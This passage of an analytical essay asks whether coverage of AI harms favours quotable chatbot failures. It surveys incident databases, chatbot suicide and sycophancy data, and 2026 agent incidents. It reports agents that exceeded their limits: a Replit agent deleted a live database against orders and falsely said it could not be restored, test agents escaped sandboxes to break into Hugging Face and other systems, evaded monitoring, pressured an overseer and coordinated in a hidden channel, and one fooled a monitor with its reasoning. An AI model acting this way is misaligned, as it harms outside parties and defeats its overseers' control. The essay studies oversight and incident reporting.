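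A few volunteers' interests can shape the whole collection. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by its sound, and suspect the number partly reflects the efforts of a small team of editors. If so, the volunteers' interests brought in a failure that is hard to notice, since a wrong judgement about a noise leaves little for the public to read or see. Depending on a few volunteers makes the counts erratic, but it does not necessarily bias them towards chatbots.

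Richards and colleagues decided not to treat the number of reports on an incident, which ranges from one to 58 in the database, as a measure of media interest. A single person often collects most of an incident's reports. One of these contributors told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when new ones contained nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

### What the databases contain

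The filters do not seem to favour quotable chatbot outputs above everything else, since these outputs are a minority even of the recorded incidents involving generative AI, where they should be most common. Li and colleagues classified 499 such incidents, and systems that produce text accounted for 219 of them. The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 cases, many of them deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) made for fraud, political deception or pornography. A system stating falsehoods as facts contributed to 56 cases, and a failure of its safety features to 13.

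Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as those depicted in deepfakes. This suggests that the databases favour conspicuous harm, of which conversational harm is only one part. A fake video is at least as easy to share as a transcript. Still, these 499 cases had passed the same filters as all the others. Li and colleagues suspect that the press gives too much coverage to sensational and familiar topics like deepfakes and misses others, such as employees secretly using AI at work.

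### What newspapers write about AI's harms

Databases keep only stories about incidents, but newspapers also cover AI's harms in general. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the best large-scale test of the thesis. It draws on English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT and the Sydney transcripts.

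The researchers searched a global news archive for 40 terms connected with AI and could download 31,252 articles from 115 news sites. They used the language model GPT-4o to select the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise each negative effect. This produced summaries of 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. The model then assigned each effect to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.

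The table gives the share of all 12,385 articles that mention each category at least once, calculated from the paper's counts for the six countries. An article can count toward several rows.

| Category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Socioeconomic and environmental harms** | Job losses, concentration of power, weak regulation, energy use | 36.1% |
| **Malicious actors and misuse** | Fraud, propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks | 33.1% |
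| **Discrimination and toxicity** | Biased decisions, hate speech, harmful advice | 20.1% |
| **AI system safety, failures and limitations** | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals | 19.1% |
| **Misinformation** | False or misleading information | 19.0% |
| **Privacy and security** | Leaked personal data, systems open to attack | 14.9% |
| **Human-computer interaction** | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of human control over decisions | 9.3% |

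Human-computer interaction was the least covered category in all six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most covered in the United States, where they made up 37.3% of articles, and in South Africa. Malicious use was the most covered in the other four countries.

These results count against a simple version of the thesis, in which the press writes about what chatbots say to people and little else. The category that includes emotional dependence on a chatbot gets the least coverage, while the category with the most coverage in the American press consists largely of structural risks. Journalists seem willing to write about AI and jobs without a chatbot's words to quote.

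The last row understates conversational harm. A chatbot's false statements belong under misinformation, and its insults and harmful advice, which could include encouraging self-harm, belong under discrimination and toxicity. Even if every article in these three categories were about a chatbot, they would make up at most 48% of the total. The real figure must be lower, because the categories also include articles about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Some chatbot failures probably fall under system failures, but adding that whole category would still leave almost a third of the articles outside all four.

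Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. Allaham and colleagues found that 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained that Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers might be slanted against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about the mortgage algorithms and the wrongful arrest. Outputs that anyone can look at and judge may therefore draw more attention from right-leaning outlets, although a few examples can't establish how much more.

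### How far does this evidence reach?

Several features of the study could have made structural risks look more prominent than they were. The study leaves out articles that the researchers couldn't download, often because of a paywall. Of the American articles they did obtain, 30% came from *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC, business outlets with a special interest in jobs and competition. GPT-4o also agreed least with human coders on human-computer interaction, scoring 0.76 compared with an average of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

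The search terms may have distorted the results in the opposite direction. They include "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" but nothing specific to recommender systems, so the study would miss an article about what TikTok's algorithm shows to teenagers unless the article also mentioned AI or another of the terms. The study may have missed much of the coverage of one important low-visibility failure.

Writing about a risk is also different from reporting a failure. The negative impacts include predictions, such as that AI could destroy humanity or that fake content could damage democracy. An article warning that automation may eliminate jobs counts as coverage of a structural risk, but it doesn't report that any particular system has failed. Newspapers could print many such warnings and still miss a faulty scoring model in a local benefits office.

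Most importantly, the number of articles is not the same as the amount of attention, because a front-page story and a short item inside the business section each count once. The figures also don't show which articles people shared or remembered a month later. Without a measure of harm, 9.3% could be too much or too little.

### Changes since 2024

The sample ends in the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it contains almost none of the coverage of chatbots and suicide. Harm from conversations with chatbots appears to have become more prominent since then. Booth reports figures from a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by type of risk. Incidents of human-computer interaction, which include delusions people developed while using ChatGPT, rose in 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell.

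A fall in reports of discrimination fits the thesis that chatbots draw attention away from biased algorithms, but it could also mean that fewer cases occurred or that the volunteers had turned to other subjects. The researchers have also not yet fully validated the tool. The figures for misinformation fit the thesis less well, because false statements by chatbots are conversational harm too.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports in the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gained share, some drew attention only intermittently, and others lost share, though the number of reports on them did not necessarily fall.

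The total number of incidents in the OECD's monitor has risen, but its home page, *AIM*, states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. An OECD presentation of the data describes the rate as stable. Journalists are writing more about AI in general, so the growing number of incidents need not mean that they have become more preoccupied with its failures.

According to Booth, reports of people using AI maliciously grew eightfold from 2022, faster than any other category in the AI Incident Database. This growth has little to do with chatbot conversations. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than all three together.

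## How common are conversational harms, beyond the famous transcripts?

Deepfakes are usually made for an audience, whereas normally only the user sees a chatbot conversation. A harmful conversation will rarely reach a newspaper or an incident database unless the user publishes it or relatives find it after a death. The famous transcripts may therefore be a few visible cases among a great many that outsiders never see. That possibility weakens the thesis that quotable chatbot failures get too much attention. If it is true, conversational harm is largely a low-visibility failure too, and its coverage could be proportionate or even too small.

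To measure how common these harms are, researchers need access to private conversations, which mostly only AI companies have. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) have published estimates of how often certain kinds of troubling conversations occur.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant at least 1.2 million people. By December 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.8 million people would now have such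 conversations every week. This is a rough extrapolation, since OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would now be 840,000 people, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

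Rare events like these are hard to count. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, a third of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. The company accepts some false alarms because stricter criteria for flagging users would miss more people who are in danger.

None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. A telephone crisis line also hears from many suicidal people, but that doesn't mean it made them suicidal. Judging harm requires knowing how the chatbot responds.

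### From people in crisis to failed responses

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to such users. They borrow their approach from epidemiology. A raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, roughly as follows:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that someone records

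To separate them, the researchers first write a "monitoring question" with four parts. For self-harm the parts are:

- Subject: conversations between US users and chatbots.
- Opportunity, the situation in which the harm could occur: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- Risk event: the chatbot encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- Timeframe: a calendar year, in this case 2024 and then 2025.

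The first two parts define the exposure, and the third defines the harm. No public source gives a number for either, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimates from partial sources:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed steady growth in between.
2. They kept the 18% or so who live in the United States, then scaled the result up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
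3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15%, which comes to about 51,000 people a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the weeks gave the number of relevant conversations in each year.
4. They multiplied these conversations by the share in which ChatGPT's default model responds badly, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, after OpenAI had released its GPT-5 model, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated it.

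| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant US conversations** | about 4 million | about 12 million | threefold |
| **Conversations in which the chatbot failed** | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| **Failures per relevant conversation** | 60% | 33% | down about 45% |
| **Matching entries in the AI Incident Database** | 2 | 12 | sixfold |

The researchers estimate that failures rose by about two-thirds, whereas someone relying on the database would think they had grown sixfold. The estimated rise came entirely from growth in the number of people using chatbots, as the failure rate per conversation fell.

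Part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 came from people looking for the problem and publishing what they found. Both entries from 2024 describe a suicide, but only six of the 12 from 2025 concern an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of the other six, three report safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to respond badly, and three describe general patterns, including OpenAI's statement about suicidal users.

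The annual totals also don't show that the trend reversed during 2025. If the same inputs are right, chatbots failed in an average of 200,000 conversations a month in 2024 but in only about 120,000 a month by the last quarter of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such reversals because it compares whole periods.

### How much of the estimate survives scrutiny?

The failure rates are the weakest input. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it chose because they were likely to cause failures, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. Applying them to every conversation about suicide probably greatly overestimates the number of failures. If the true rates were a tenth as high, chatbots would have failed in 240,000 conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

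An error of that kind would not affect the comparison between the two years if it was equally large in both. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory responses about self-harm became 65% less common in ordinary use, which gives some support to the last improvement in the calculation, from 20% to 8%.

The earlier improvement is more doubtful. The calculation implies that bad responses became 87% less common from the older GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5. But when clinicians compared the two models' answers in difficult conversations about self-harm, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the clinicians' figure is more accurate, failures per conversation fell by less than a third between 2024 and 2025, not by 45%.

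The calculation also treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. That is a large assumption for Character.AI, a companion app that had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that companion apps are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so an average for all chatbots could hide a much higher risk for teenagers. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable figures by May 2026.

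To allow for errors, the researchers ran a simulation in which each estimate of failures could be wrong by a factor of about two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of about 1.5. In 58.6% of the runs, exposure grew while failures per conversation fell, and in 9.8%, failures per conversation rose. The remaining runs were too close to call. The error factors are rough guesses, so these percentages suggest that the conclusion is plausible but not secure.

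Even an exact count of failed responses would not show how many people were harmed. OpenAI counts a response as a failure if it does not fully comply with the behaviour the company wants, so a sympathetic reply that never mentioned a crisis line might fail. Most people who receive an inadequate reply presumably do not go on to hurt themselves, while for a few the reply may contribute to a death, but nobody knows the proportions.

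The estimate also excludes people whom chatbots help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must consider net harm by subtracting the harm that chatbots prevent. They cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Some of these people may have nobody else to talk to late at night, and a chatbot that persuades one of them to call a crisis line may save a life without leading to a lawsuit or a news story. Measuring this benefit would require comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot, which is much harder than counting bad responses.

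The figures give some support to heavy coverage of the subject, because conversations about suicide are common enough that even a small rate of serious failure would harm many people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Suicide is the gravest subject people bring to chatbots, but they also ask for advice on quarrels, relationships and work. The main worry in these conversations is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

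Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all 2,000 were, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give bad advice in general, because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict. On a broader set of requests for advice, though, the models still endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did.

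The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people to test whether flattery matters. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot, assigned at random.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined disputes, which were a less realistic test. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

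This is good evidence that flattery can change people's judgement, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it or not. It is weaker evidence on dependence, despite the paper's title, because being happy to use a chatbot again after one session is not dependence. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised, and Cheng and colleagues chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. A friend who always takes one's side might have much the same effect, but the experiments did not test this, since they compared only two versions of a chatbot.

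### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, working from summaries instead of users' own words. They wanted to know how often a conversation could "disempower" the user by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or taking over personal decisions and actions. The models rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

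| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| **Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs** | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| **Signs that the user had adopted a false belief** | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| **Signs that the user had acted against their own values** | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| **Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis** | about 1 in 300 |
| **Moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle** | about 8% |

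Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates also vary widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had rates of moderate or severe potential below 1%, while the rate for health was about 5%. Someone who asks Claude about their marriage every evening may therefore face much more risk than someone who mainly asks it to fix code.

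In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Distorted beliefs didn't often come from false information Claude had invented. Much more commonly, the user already believed something doubtful, Claude agreed, and the user then built on that belief.

Loss of independent judgement often took an even more ordinary form. Users asked Claude what to write to a partner or someone they were dating, appeared to send its words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Some regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs usually expressed no regret, presumably because they still believed them.

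In conversations with signs of dependence, some users asked Claude for guidance before almost every action, even whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from other people. The study can't establish whether Claude displaced that support or lonely people turned to Claude because they lacked it.

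Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, and this was true even of conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief.

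Users' ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses for training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. That is less alarming than the users' ratings would suggest, although the test used only 360 artificial prompts. The result also means that ordinary training may not correct the problem.

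All these rates are approximate. The researchers report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as agreement with "severe". They regard the rates of actual false beliefs and regretted actions as minimums, because many users will never return to tell Claude what happened. False alarms could make the rates too high, as they could with OpenAI's figures. The results also come from one company's product, in a study its employees helped write, and people who use Claude may differ from those who use ChatGPT or Character.AI.

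### The transcripts that nobody posts

The famous episodes are a poor guide to these quieter harms. Sydney became hostile to its users and Grok praised Hitler, while the chatbots in both studies did damage by being agreeable. Failures of this kind are less likely to become public, because someone a chatbot flatters has less reason to post the exchange than someone it insults, and may not realise that anything went wrong.

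Some of these replies would be quotable if they became public. For example, Claude answered some users' fears of persecution with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". By contrast, a well-written breakup message looks harmless even when quoted in full, because the harm is that the user let a chatbot make the decision. People who judge by the quotable cases will therefore misjudge which conversational harms are typical, as well as how chatbots compare with other AI systems.

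Shocking quotations can also mislead readers about how the gravest harms develop. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that Megan Garcia's son had talked to a Character.AI persona for months, and that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A filter that checks replies one at a time could therefore approve them all.

ChatGPT has also been particularly weak in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can break down in them and that the software meant to block dangerous content sometimes underestimates how severe it is. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A reporter who types one alarming question into a new chat would learn little about either the weakness or the improvement. The chatbot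 may give the reporter a crisis line number but respond very differently to someone who has confided in it for months.

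## Were the errors of AI agents overlooked?

A person who confides in a chatbot sees every reply, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent often sees only the result and a short summary the agent wrote. The steps in between, which can number in the thousands, go into a log that a company usually holds.

If failures without a quotable output go unnoticed, agents' errors should be among them. Until 2026 there were few public cases to test this against. AI companies then disclosed a series of errors by their own agents, some of them months old, and governments had to decide how seriously to take them.

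### Actions, logs and summaries

Bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone reads it and is influenced by it. When an agent deletes a file or submits a form, the harm may be done before anyone reads its output. The agent's summary may also omit the problem. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

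The log is better evidence, but it is much harder to use than a chatbot transcript. It records the agent's commands and their results, often along with its "chain of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem. One run can last more than a day. A reader also has to know what the agent was allowed to do, since the same command may be routine in a test system and disastrous in a live one.

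### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The best-known early case became public because the agent's words were easy to quote. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

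When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin posted screenshots on X, news organisations around the world repeated the confession, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

The confession was probably not the only reason for the coverage. Lemkin had a large following, and an agent that wipes a database against orders makes a good story even in paraphrase. But the quotation shaped the story. The word "panicked" draws attention to the agent's state of mind, although a model's account of its own motives is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour. The more useful fact was that Replit had let an agent under test instructions reach a customer's live data. The company responded by separating the two.

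### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could exploit security flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

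There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May. The server became an improvised message board, although the agents were supposed to work separately. In late May, one internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents' activity put the server out of service. The security team repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what the message board meant.

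This history counts against the idea that agents' errors go unnoticed because agents produce no text. These agents wrote a great deal to one another in rough but readable English, called themselves a "swarm" and sometimes remarked that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. Several of these lines, written in July, were quotable enough for headlines. Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier messages in May, but the people responding to the July outage did not know about the board, and nobody outside the company could have read it.

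### What other developers found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

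Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had therefore been in its files for up to three months. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

More cases followed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during a test. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, mentions an agent that used fake online profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project. Also on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents involving its models. Meta disclosed a case too. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script*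 (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search had missed. It then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. This larger search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

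### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September the count seemed to rise sharply. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around restrictions and trying to avoid monitoring.

The article's unnamed sources told Mills that most of the incidents were "not known to have caused real-world harm", but did not say how many had caused harm. That wording covers both incidents that investigators had cleared and incidents whose effects nobody had yet traced. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) asked about the incidents not covered by "most", a fair question that the article does not answer.

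The total also includes both failed and successful attempts, and some come from exercises in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate yields a large count. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. At that rate, 1 million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had designed the experiment so that the model could not complete the task without leaving, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

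The figure of tens of thousands therefore measures harm no better than a raw count of chatbot scandals does, but it shows how many agent errors can exist before the public hears of more than a handful.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Another set of errors came to light on 9 October. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had breached its systems.

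In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police learned the truth in early October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases in this group had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Unlike a chatbot's victim, the recipients had little chance of recognising an AI failure by themselves, because an incomplete form looks like the work of a careless applicant and police forces also receive false tips from people.

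### The federal response

The White House reacted on the day it heard about the forms. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI, said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force called this process "not optional" in its statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement set no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a way for companies to report them.

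In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are all voluntary and range from limiting what an agent can access to preserving evidence, notifying the government and informing the public.

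The guidance calls these failures "control incidents". A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not any outsider is harmed. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The agencies separately define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

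These definitions can cover less visible failures because they don't require a victim, a headline or a memorable sentence. A company that followed the guidance would record an agent's escape from a test even if the agent did nothing afterwards. But the company would have to look for such escapes, and in most cases no one else could. Fischer and Presta noted at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required the company to report what it found.

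The disclosures don't account for the whole response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on this subject with more than 400 participants on 14 May, two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two representatives in Congress cited the intrusion as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act they introduced on 23 July, but that the draft was dated 13 July. The intrusion may have brought the bill more attention, but it can't have given the sponsors the idea.

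### Unread or undisclosed?

The 2026 cases can support either side. Agents entered other organisations' systems and nobody noticed for months, as the thesis predicts. But once companies disclosed these events, politicians and officials responded quickly, although few of them can have read the logs. On this reading, secrecy had delayed the response, and the lack of a transcript hardly mattered.

The dates help to separate the two explanations.

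| Error | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems** | January | August | 9 September |
| **Three other incidents in Claude's security tests** | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| **OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face** | 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
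| **Claude model sends a false murder tip** | July | Late September | 9 October |
| **Claude model files visa applications** | May and August | Late September | 9 October |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the error. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, then became public within weeks. These errors stayed hidden mainly because nobody had read the logs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, apart from some high-risk tests, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests.

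Other cases fit the secrecy explanation better, because the companies knew about the failures and chose when to report them. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, it waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's delay was longer.

The table is also biased, because it can only contain errors that somebody eventually found and published. Most of the dates come from the companies, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected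 the network logs of its tests and who was supposed to review them. The office also complained that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

Even with full access to a model's logs, reading them is sometimes not enough to explain what it did. One Claude model wrote repeatedly in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation while it attacked real computers. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. By September it had rerun parts of the log with the evidence changed, and found that making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and wrote that it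 should not have made such strong claims from the model's words alone.

An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the same log made a similar mistake. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and would have let the attack pass, which shows that a striking sentence from an agent can hide an error as well as expose one.

### What made people react

The reaction to the Hugging Face disclosure is evidence against the view that AI failures need a quotable output to get attention, because it didn't depend on anything quotable from an agent. Within weeks of the disclosure, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

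Parts of the response were slow, though. On the day of the Axios report, Marcus complained that the Trump administration had done nothing. The task force made its demand 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, prompted by one of the least harmful of the disclosed errors. That error left twenty visa forms unprocessed, which did far less damage than an intrusion into dozens of servers.

Officials may have responded so strongly because the forms had reached the government's own website, or because the task force had only just begun work and wanted to show its authority. But anyone can also understand the forms and the murder tip in one sentence, like a chatbot's insult, without knowing what a server is. This suggests that an error needs to be easy to explain if it is to attract attention, and that a quotation is only one way to make it so.

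The Hugging Face story had its own advantage in getting attention, because machines that escape and attack other machines are a familiar fear. The agent errors that drew a reaction in 2026 were therefore mostly dramatic or absurd. They are weak evidence of how the public would treat an agent that made dull mistakes.

### Mistakes in ordinary work

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to combine three spreadsheets, and it drops 12 rows. The totals look plausible, and the agent reports success. The error is not a control incident under the federal definition, because the agent stayed within its limits and did the job badly. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would probably have missed it too, because the first stage screened for signs of internet access.

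The rates from the 2026 investigations concern more spectacular behaviour. In a simulated security test with no permitted solution, the model behind one of Anthropic's incidents took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they cannot be converted into an error rate for bookkeeping or scheduling, where nothing pushes the agent to break out. Anthropic's October report is closer to ordinary work because it covers the company's internal use of Claude, but it gives examples without a rate.

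To measure how many dull mistakes are overlooked, researchers would have to give agents routine tasks with known answers, then compare the finished work with the agent's summary and what the user noticed. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents make 50 errors in 1,000 tasks. If their summaries mention 30 and users catch another 10, then 10 errors per 1,000 tasks go unnoticed. Counting complaints or escapes would not reveal that rate.

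Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, that Meta's agent system Muse quickly passed 4 million users after its release in September. If each user gave it one task a week, the invented rate would mean 40,000 unseen errors every week. Many would be trivial, such as booking a meeting in the wrong room, but others could alter a payment or a patient's record.

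For some agents, even the developer has no log to search. Matias and Zhang note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have difficulty seeing what goes wrong. They recommend that incident reporting cover everyone involved in deploying an agent. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers may hold the only record of what the agent did, and has little reason to check it while the results look right.

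## Which failures show only in statistics across many people?

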